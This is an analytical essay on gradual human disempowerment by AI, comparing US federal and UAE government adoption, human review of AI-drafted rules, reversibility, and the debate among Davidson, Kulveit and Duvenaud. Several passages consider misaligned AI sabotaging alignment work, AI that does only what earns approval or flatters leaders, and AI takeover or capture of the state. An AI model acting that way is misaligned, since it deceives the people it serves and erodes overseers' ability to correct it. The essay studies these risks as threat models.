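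Even 69 percent probably overstates how fast real use grew. OMB clarified its reporting instructions in both 2024 and 2025, which may have led agencies to list uses they had previously left out. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses. She also pointed to NASA, whose count rose from about 18 uses to 425. That rise is more than a quarter of the total increase in the Brookings figures.

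The mix of AI has also shifted toward generative AI, which writes text or makes images. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the number of generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while their total number of AI uses doubled.

The inventory also leaves out a lot of federal AI use. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the Defense Department doesn't have to take part, and other agencies report ordinary commercial AI products only in consolidated form. A clerk's use of a chatbot to shorten letters therefore probably doesn't increase the inventory's count of 3,611.

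A count of AI uses doesn't measure how much an agency depends on each one. A tool that three people are testing counts the same as a system that sorts every benefit claim. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the uses, about half. Among uses whose stage is known, Brookings found nearly 60 percent still in a pilot or an earlier phase, leaving about four in ten in regular operation.

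The 445 uses that agencies label "high-impact" matter most for dispensability. In 2024, agencies had to flag any AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that forms "the principal basis" for the outcome. Most of the flagged uses that researchers could match across the two years kept their label, but 32 lost it, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of those cases, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for the decision. That could be formally true even if an official accepts the system's advice every time. Agencies also left out some of the required information on testing, monitoring or appeals for over 85 percent of the high-impact uses they had deployed, so outsiders can't easily tell what the official still contributes.

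### Chatbots and a smaller workforce

Access to chatbots has spread faster than the inventory suggests. The Department of Health and Human Services gave its entire staff ChatGPT in September 2025. That December, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site offering Google's Gemini and later other models, to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. More than a million had used it by February 2026. That number has presumably grown since, but it counts people who tried a chatbot, and most of their offices could have kept working without it.

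The Department of Transportation has more ambitious plans. According to news reports in January 2026, it plans to have Gemini write first drafts of regulations and to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review within 30 days. At a demonstration, staff heard that AI could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing.

The US federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025, as about 317,000 people left and 68,000 joined. Most of those who left took resignation offers or retired, and their agencies had no AI systems that could do their jobs. The cuts could still increase reliance on AI, since an office that has lost its experienced staff has more reason to use it and fewer people who can do the work without it. But Brookings suggests that federal employees became more hesitant about AI because the administration linked it so openly to job cuts.

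### The Emirates' two-year target

The UAE's plans go further. In April 2025, its Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to draft and revise laws with AI, and said this could speed up lawmaking by 70 percent. Nineteen months later, the AI system was still in development. In a speech reported in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government hopes to make it available in 2027. The target is still to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent. The system would connect laws with court rulings, public services and public opinion, look for gaps, and propose drafts for specialists to review.

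In April 2026, the UAE government added a much broader target of having AI agents run half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. The announcement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, refers to "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says ministers will be assessed partly on how quickly they adopt agentic AI.

Most of the work that followed was preparation. The prime minister reviewed progress in May (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*). In August, more than 100 officials attended a workshop to launch the strategy part of the project (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). In October, officials in Dubai, one of the seven emirates, were still preparing to assess hundreds of possible uses of AI at 33 public bodies (The National,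 *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services*, 2026).

*UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the UAE Cabinet approved the strategy itself only in late November. The Cabinet also endorsed FedAI, a shared platform through which 17 partners will supply AI to government bodies. Mira, an assistant for people using public services, is due in March 2027. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) reports that the companies will help train more than 80,000 government employees in AI.

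The UAE government has approved an AI adviser for the Cabinet. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes 32 AI assistants that will analyse policies and legislation, make recommendations to ministers and follow up on whether the ministers' decisions are carried out.

By the end of November, almost a third of the two years had passed, and the government had apparently not published how much of the 50 percent it had converted. It is also unclear what the percentage refers to. Federal bodies completed 308 million digital transactions over the past year through 1,633 online services. If the target counts services, the government could meet it by handing the 817 least-used ones to AI agents, and most people might never notice. Handing over a few of the busiest services would affect far more people but add little to the percentage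 converted.

### How a rule gets written

Whether officials have become dispensable depends on what they do at each stage of their work. Suppose an engineer at the US transport department wants a new rule on how often trucking firms must inspect their brakes. She gives an AI system the crash data, the law that authorises the rule and three options to compare, and it drafts the rule and estimates the costs. She still decides what problem to solve. That would change if the system monitored crash data, selected brake inspections as the problem to address and sent her a finished draft to forward. The Emirati system is meant to do something similar for laws.

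Her colleagues then check the draft. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of how AI safeguards can fail, lists what reviewers need for this to be more than a formality: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to step in and a way to change the result. They will probably run short of time first. If five reviewers each work 1,600 hours a year and check 20 drafts in total, they can spend 400 hours on each draft. If AI triples the number of drafts and the department keeps only two reviewers, that falls to 53 hours. The reviewers still have the same authority, but they no longer have time to redo the cost estimate.

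US law usually requires the department to publish its proposal and respond to significant public comments. Trucking companies could use AI to write thousands of comments, and the department could use AI to sort and answer them. No person might then read a letter that a driver wrote herself. To keep this stage meaningful, officials would have to read at least a random sample of the comments themselves and be able to reopen the draft.

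The White House reviews the more important rules, and the transport secretary or a deputy signs them. Secretaries have always signed documents they haven't read, relying on more junior staff to warn them of problems. The signature becomes a formality once nobody is left who could warn them, or once refusing to sign would mean a year's wait because nobody can write an alternative. If the secretary hasn't rejected a draft for three years, the drafts may be excellent or the review may be worthless, and the department could find out which by planting errors in some drafts.

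Finally, a trucking firm can sue, and a court can strike down a rule that the department can't justify. That protection would weaken if AI could produce a plausible justification for any rule, or if the department could issue a replacement within a week of losing a case that took two years. Al Hammadi gave a simpler example, a trade licence that an AI agent processes and issues. She said the applicant must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision. The right to object would offer little protection if the same AI decided the objection.

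An Emirati law faces fewer outside checks than an American regulation. The Federal National Council, the UAE's parliament, is advisory, and the rulers of the emirates appoint half of its members. If the specialists who review AI-drafted laws stopped checking them properly, the council could do little to make up for it.

### Whether an office could go back

Any one of these changes might be reasonable, but Sienicki and Sienicki warn that reasonable delegations can add up until officials keep formal authority without real influence. They also say that delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the system or change the rules it works under. The loss of influence is permanent only if there is no realistic way to restore it. Their analysis is conceptual and includes no data on actual governments, but it suggests what to test.

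The simplest test is to take AI away from a random share of an office's cases for a month and record the backlog and the mistakes. Staff who cope have shown that they could survive an outage. A permanent return is harder, because the office would need enough trained people to handle every case. If each experienced person can train one beginner at a time, then

years to recover = years of training × log₂(staff needed ÷ staff who still have the skill)

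An office that needs 40 rule-writers, each of whom takes two years to train, would recover in four years if it had ten experienced writers left and in almost nine if it had two. If it had none, it would have to find teachers elsewhere.

The office might take a long time to reach that position. If a tenth of its writers left every year and it replaced none of them, it would fall from 40 writers to ten in about 13 years and to two in 28. Layoffs could cut as many in a month. These timelines assume that the remaining writers keep their skills, which they may not if AI does all the writing, so the office should also have them draft something unaided from time to time.

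Sahoo suggests reserving some important decisions for people even where AI would be faster, because people's ability to deliberate weakens without use. In Sahoo's simulations, milder measures, such as letting people contest AI decisions, only delay the point of no return to 25–35 years. Those numbers are shaky, but the argument that people need to practice deliberating doesn't depend on them.

According to Brookings, contractors helped develop 72 percent of the deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details. Agencies have advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Without such staff, an agency that wants to replace a system may struggle even to work out what that system has been doing.

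A dispute in early 2026 gave a rough idea of how long government agencies might need to stop using an AI system. In February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on certain military uses. He gave the Defense Department and other heavy users six months to phase them out. A federal judge blocked the order in March, so it is unknown how long the phase-out would have taken. Returning to human work after several years of automation would surely take longer than giving up one company's AI when rival products are available.

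A government office has gone from using AI to relying on it when returning to its old procedures would take five years rather than a few weeks. This holds whatever share of the work AI does, and even if the office has kept all its staff. By this standard, most American agencies are probably still only using AI, though the published figures can't confirm it.

### What speeds governments up and what slows them down

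Orders from national leaders have pushed adoption in both countries. Three successive US administrations have made AI in government a priority, partly to keep the country competitive. The UAE wants its government to be the first in the world to use AI agents on a large scale. Low prices also encourage adoption. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US agencies their chatbots for a dollar for the first year. An agency risks very little by trying AI at that price, but how hard it is to stop using it later depends on which staff the agency has let go in the meantime.

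American agencies face many practical obstacles to using AI. The technologists Brookings interviewed described cautious managers and a shortage of skilled staff. Budgeting also starts a year and a half before the financial year in which an agency can spend the money. On METR's trend, the length of task AI can handle grows about 32-fold in that time, so agencies must request money for a system long before anyone knows what it will be able to do.

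Courts can also stop American agencies, as the Anthropic case showed, and officials worry about who will be held responsible for an AI system's mistakes. Unions have become a weaker obstacle because an executive order in March 2025 ended collective bargaining at many agencies. In the UAE, workers have no legal right to form unions or strike, and no election can remove the rulers who set the target.

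The UAE has weaker political checks than the United States and has made decisions faster, but it does not appear to be well ahead in relying on AI. By November 2026 it had produced mostly plans and partnerships, while American agencies had well over a thousand AI uses in operation. Training people and connecting old databases takes time even where nobody can object. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since the United States has a far larger government and publishes an inventory, whereas the UAE may have working systems it hasn't described in public. Two countries are also too few to separate the effect of political checks from that of size or wealth.

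The UAE also has a political reason to keep its officials. Citizens are a small minority of its population, and government jobs have long been one of the main ways the state shares its oil wealth with them. The state might keep officials employed even after automating their work, in which case it would be impossible to tell from staffing figures whether it still needed them.

The UAE's weaker checks on government may matter more after it adopts AI than before. In the United States, slow budgeting delays AI adoption, but it would equally delay an agency that wanted to rehire people. Independent courts, newspapers and auditors are more useful after adoption, because they can discover that an office has stopped checking its AI and embarrass it publicly. The UAE has much less of this independent scrutiny, so over-reliance on AI there would be harder to notice and easier for the government to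 ignore.

### Whom a government's AI serves

Losing the ability to go back would matter less if AI governed better than people do, which Davidson thinks is possible. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* criticises the gradual-disempowerment paper for assuming that handing decisions to AI is bad. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could give them more effective control over what happens, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. He compares human decision-making in that future to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. For oversight, he suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests.

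An AI system that has read every crash report may well write a better brake rule than a tired engineer. Kulveit responds by asking whom the government's AI is aligned to. He asks because he expects officials to lose real power, either to the state's own AI or to a dictator. Davidson answered that an AI aligned to the state should pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. But formal goals conflict. A strict brake rule saves lives and raises the price of freight, and the law rarely specifies how many dollars a life is worth, so whoever decides how the AI weighs the two is making policy.

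Kulveit defines ordinary alignment as doing roughly what the developer wants, so an aligned AI used by a government could still follow its supplier's wishes. Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled partly over this, since each wanted the final say on what the company's models would do for the government. In the UAE, the rulers already choose the Cabinet, so an AI adviser that did what they wanted would change little about who is in charge, but it could make them less dependent on officials who might object.

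Better advice also helps only leaders who want it. A commenter asked why political leaders today so often appoint or listen to bad advisers. Davidson, trying to make the best case against his own view, imagines states that prefer AI that flatters their motives. Emirati ministers' assessments depend on the speed of AI adoption, so they would have little reason to welcome an AI adviser that told them to slow down.

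Davidson is also relaxed because he thinks people can respond to gradual disempowerment as it happens, with AI to help them. This is a good argument as long as they can still take back decisions from AI. A government could get most of the benefits he describes by delegating widely while paying enough people to stay in practice and take over if necessary. But those people would look like waste in every budget, and both governments are adopting AI partly to save money.

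## How the three speeds affect one another

One way economic change reaches the state is through budgets. Cheap AI makes human officials look expensive, so an office lets them go and then has nobody left who could take over from the software. If the economy, culture and the state affect one another in many such ways, estimating the speed of each separately will give the wrong answer. One fast system could speed up the other two, or two slow ones could slow it down.

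### How a loss in one system reaches the others

Markets, governments and culture can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate firms or public opinion restrains governments. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can also influence one another in ways that harm people. Their example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to sway governments and shape attitudes to smoking.

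The tobacco case also gives a rough idea of how slowly the checks can work. Researchers had strong evidence by the early 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer. Taxes, advertising bans and a change in fashion eventually worked against the industry, but 42 percent of American adults still smoked in 1965, and that share took almost sixty years to fall to 12 percent.

AI companies can use the same links. A company that earns more by replacing staff can spend more on lobbying for rules that let it replace more of them. Most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies that invest heavily in advanced AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that nobody has to plan the result. Companies resist regulation to protect future profits, states back AI to keep up with rivals, and some people who love an AI companion want others to stop looking down on them for it.

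Influence can travel along these links very quickly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users had become attached to the old model that the company brought it back in less than a week. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that nobody had wanted or designed this attachment, yet it directed resources towards keeping an AI running. The case is mild because people asked for something and got it, and because OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

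Kulveit and colleagues accept that humans may lose influence over the economy, culture and the state at different rates. They doubt that the loss would stay confined to the system where it happens fastest, because whoever profits from it would have the means and a motive to weaken human influence over the other two.

### Who depends on whom for money

Attempts to protect people in one system can also weaken their position in another. Suppose AI displaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food and pay rent, so the economy goes on serving them. But they used to fund the government and now live on its payments, so they have lost economic leverage over it and it has gained leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the economy now serves people only as long as the state keeps paying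 them, and the state has its own reasons to stop.

Duvenaud thinks the payments would also set people against one another. When people earn their own living, a neighbour's success usually doesn't leave them worse off. If everyone depends on a shared budget that they can't enlarge by working, more for one group means less for another, and he compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for food. The government would have to decide whose way of life deserved support, so the loss of earned income would also affect culture, by giving people a reason to attack ways of life they now tolerate.

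In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests a way for people to avoid depending permanently on the state. The government would tax AI to give everyone some money, make them invest it, and let them spend only the yearly returns. After that, people would have an income without further redistribution. At a 5 percent return, an income of $30,000 a year requires $600,000 of capital. For some 270 million American adults, that comes to about $160 trillion, nearly as much as all US households owned in 2025. If AI raised returns to 18 percent, the total would be about $45 trillion.

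Kulveit objected that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so people would depend on the state more than before. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. The commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf replied persuasively that a worker who loses her savings can still earn wages, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Davidson's scheme would still be safer than yearly payments, because a government can quietly let a payment shrink in each budget but would have to seize capital openly.

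The burden can also shift between culture and the state. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would limit that power but also expose the government to whatever ideas AI had helped spread.

### Why good systems might not protect one another

Davidson wondered why the three systems, which start out serving people fairly well, wouldn't help keep one another that way. He had read the paper as saying that people lose economic power first and, as a result, lose their influence over culture and the state. On that reading, people who kept their wealth would also keep that influence.

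One of the paper's co-authors replied that this treats the economy as if it existed in isolation. The co-author worries less about people failing to get a basic income than about the idea that handing power to AI quickly is good winning out. Culture and the economy may well be tightly coupled, the co-author added, but both could still go wrong together. Davidson conceded that ordinary competition could make such ideas popular even if nobody had become poorer. But he would call that competitive pressure to hand power to misaligned AI, and sees little need to describe it as three systems interacting.

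Some arithmetic helps to show what they disagree about. Suppose people lose some influence in one system, and the others respond by adding a further loss k times as large, which provokes another response of the same proportion, and so on. As long as k lies between −1 and 1,

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the total loss is twice the first loss, and if k is 0.9, it is ten times as large. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. If the other systems counteract the first loss, k is negative, and at −0.5 they undo a third of it. Davidson expects k to be negative, while the co-author fears it is positive. The fact that the systems serve people well today doesn't show who is right, because k describes how they respond to a disturbance.

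Nobody has measured anything like k, and its sign could change. A government whose revenue from wage taxes was collapsing would have to bargain with its citizens, as declining oil states did, but once it had learned to tax AI, it might side with the companies. Kulveit and colleagues suggest looking for early signs in activities that convert one kind of power into another, such as lobbying and financial regulation, and tracking how much of that work AI does.

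### A simple model of lag

How long the other systems take to respond matters as much as how strongly they do. The following model is only an illustration and has no data behind it. Let E be how much the economy needs people, from 1 (as much as today) to 0 (not at all). Let C be the same for a system that follows the economy, such as culture or the state. Each year C moves towards E by a fraction of the gap between them:

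dC/dt = (E − C) ÷ τ

Here dC/dt is the yearly change in C, and τ is the lag in years. With a gap of 0.5 and a lag of 25 years, for example, C falls by 0.02 a year. If E drops steadily from 1 to 0 over T years, then by year T the follower has moved this share of the way:

1 − (τ ÷ T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

The table gives that share for the 5 to 30 years it might take the economy to stop needing most workers. A two-year lag would fit a government that reacts within one term of office, a ten-year lag is roughly that of the oil states, and a 25-year lag is about a generation.

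| Years until the economy no longer needs people | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 21% | 9% |
| 10 | 80% | 37% | 18% |
| 30 | 93% | 68% | 42% |

If the economy's need for people fell to zero over ten years and culture or the state followed with a generational lag, it would still need people about four-fifths as much as today at the end of that decade. With a two-year lag, it would have almost completely caught up with the economy by then.

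The state keeps changing after the economy has finished displacing people. With a 25-year lag, the state reaches the halfway point of its own change in about year 20 if the economic displacement takes 5 years, in year 22 or 23 if it takes 10, and in year 34 if it takes 30. Slowing the displacement from 5 years to 30 therefore delays the state's halfway point by only 14 years. It also shortens the period in which employers no longer need people but the state mostly still does, from about 15 years to 4. A slower displacement would give people more time overall, but less time after the danger had become obvious.

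This version assumes that the economy takes no notice of the state. Suppose instead that a state that fully needs its people can halve the pace of automation, perhaps through licensing rules, and that its resistance weakens as C falls:

dE/dt = −0.1 × (1 − 0.5C)

An economy that would otherwise stop needing people in ten years takes about 18 years if the state's lag is 25 years, and about 15 if the lag is two. A state that changes slowly would then protect people in two ways, by continuing to need them itself and by making employers continue to need them. The effect would reverse if the government were promoting automation.

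### Where a smooth curve misleads

The model tracks how fast each system's need for people changes, which is different from how fast people's influence over it changes. It also assumes that all change is gradual, although governments often make sudden decisions. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Canadian health officials would have preferred longer lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the government cut them short because it needed people back at work. He added that in the summer of 2025, New Brunswick banned even walks in the woods because of the fire risk but let industrial activity continue. If he is right, economic need can restrain a government within weeks, and that restraint could disappear just as fast. However, vaccines and impatient voters also helped end the lockdowns, so it is hard to tell how much the need for workers contributed.

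Thresholds are another problem. If a few thousand soldiers are enough to block a coup, C could stay close to 1 for decades and then drop within a year or two as the last of them left. The smooth curve, fitted to the early years, would have predicted a long, gradual decline.

The economy may not move first. The UAE has ordered half of its government's operations to use AI agents, while most of its employers still rely on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to push governments toward using AI, particularly in defence. Culture could also move first if, before AI could do most jobs, enough people came to believe that it deserved power. If either the state or culture did move first, a forecast that assumed it would lag behind employment would predict its changes too late.

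### Losing political power before comfort

Duvenaud expects slow change to end in a fast event. People's ties to the state would weaken while they still lived comfortably, and then there would most likely be a coup or a takeover by what he calls a "weird quasi-cartel government".

Work can give people physical means of exerting political influence. In early 2022, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement drove to Ottawa and blocked its centre for about three weeks. Duvenaud argues that they had trucks because they had jobs. If trucks drove themselves, the same people could still march, but the government could clear them away much more easily.

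Wiblin doubted that a country like Britain would cancel elections as soon as AI replaced its workers, because people there value democracy for its own sake. Duvenaud agreed that the change would probably be gradual, with support for democracy fading and objections losing force. He therefore expects political change to lag behind economic change, but thinks the lag may end abruptly. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* warns that other disasters could come earlier and more dramatically, and treats gradual disempowerment as a major danger if the world survives them.

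A long lag looks less comforting on this view, because a society that remains half-disempowered for a generation has more time to recover but is also exposed for longer. Suppose that once people's ties to the state have weakened, there is a 2 percent chance each year that somebody seizes power for good. The chance is then about 18 percent over 10 years and about 40 percent over 25. The 2 percent is invented, but any steady risk accumulates in this way.

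### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the cost of running a given quality of AI falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. If AI and human research effort were equal one year and kept growing at these rates, their total would be 13 times as large the next.

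More research effort doesn't translate directly into faster progress, and the gains are expected to be uneven. Mathematics and computer simulation could advance very quickly, but drug development would still have to wait for clinical trials.

To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The United States launches the Manhattan Project in October 1926 and bombs Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People still think, argue and learn at their normal speed; if they sped up too, history would be the same, only shorter. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare their situation to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

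At that pace, forty years of technological change would happen during a four-year presidential term. Fifteen years' worth would happen in the year and a half between when a US agency starts planning its budget and when it can spend the money.

People who expect culture and the state to take generations to change see that slowness as protection, while MacAskill and Moorhouse see it as a source of bad decisions. Both views can be right, because the same slow procedures protect existing rights and delay new laws. A constitution that takes ten years to amend makes it hard for a government to abolish elections, but also hard to add a rule about who may command a robot army. People would keep their existing protections, but most of these rest on laws written when every official and soldier was human.

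### Whether slowness gives time to respond

Davidson argues for leaving much of the problem until later. Gradual disempowerment would unfold in public, he says, so people would understand it far better once it had begun, and they would have powerful AI to help them. In the extreme case, where everyone was losing everything, they would also have a very strong reason to act. A coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, may be impossible to stop by the time anybody notices it, and the people or machines behind it will fight back.

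He also argues that gradual disempowerment would require AI that is somewhat misaligned, but not enough to seize power, and he doubts that this middle state could last. During the years the process would take, millions of AI systems could be working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would make progress, and each improvement would help with the next. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, but then the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. He allows for an exception in which the systems neither help with the work nor sabotage it, and do only what earns them approval.

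The co-author who answered him on the economy thinks people could solve alignment and still not use the solution. Suppose a well-aligned system costs a firm 20 percent more to run than a slightly misaligned one. In an industry with profit margins of 5 percent, no firm could afford to switch alone, and years of further research would help only if they closed the cost gap. Kulveit and colleagues argue that laws face a related problem, because the more expensive a limit on AI is, the more firms gain by evading it. A country that accepts the cost alone may also fall behind one whose people have already lost their influence.

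The disagreement then depends on how easily states and companies could coordinate. Davidson expects this to be fairly easy because only a few of them lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers would warn their leaders of what was coming. Duvenaud replies that people can see a disaster approaching and still fail to stop it, as before the First World War. The co-author adds that there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation, and that some leaders might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI does as it likes afterwards.

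Davidson himself raised one of the best objections, which is that each country needs an inspector it can trust before it can create one. Before one country's AI can trust another's, it has to inspect the other's training data and code. The second country will refuse because it can't be sure that the inspector won't pass on its secrets.

The number of competing states may matter a great deal. At a conference Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant responded with a model in which two rival powers settle into a stable pattern and still spend a lot on welfare. If that result is right, a world led by the United States and China could be safer in this respect than one with six contenders. But we can infer little from a two-power model about how quickly things would worsen with a third.

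Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is much less reassuring for most people than for the leaders he has in mind, because if a few dozen politicians and executives coordinated well enough to stay in charge, everybody else might still lose their influence.

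Duvenaud describes a race between improving coordination and declining human influence. People have a lot of influence now but coordinate poorly. AI should make coordination easier, for instance by enforcing agreements that nobody could enforce before. The outcome depends on whether these tools arrive while people can still decide what to use them for. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that helped them organise an effective protest, so the public might get weaker help than officials.

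Davidson's case for waiting is strongest for visible, reversible problems such as falling wages, and weak for anything people can secure only while others still need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of agreements to share power, which a group has little reason to sign once it expects to win. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, published in October 2026, reports that researchers think the time to prepare is now. It is less clear how to prepare, and *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* finds no good solution among those proposed so far.

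### Whether voters could slow automation

Responding in time also requires a way to slow AI down. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise protection from AI and then find they have no practical way to slow automation. Frustrated voters would turn to someone who seemed more sincere, but that person would fail too. He adds that governments don't let people vote on matters the government considers important enough, and that nobody ever held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

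He may be too pessimistic about the means of slowing AI. AI runs in data centres, which need land and power, so land-use rules are a practical way to slow part of it. But a developer that one town turns away can build in another, or abroad. Even a wide ban on construction would limit the amount of AI that companies could run, but it wouldn't determine which jobs or government decisions AI could take over.

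It is also hard to tell how firmly voters would resist. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still use it every day, vote on other issues and choose the cheaper automated service. A referendum on keeping human caseworkers in a benefits office, with the extra tax stated on the ballot, would test their resistance much better than an opinion poll.
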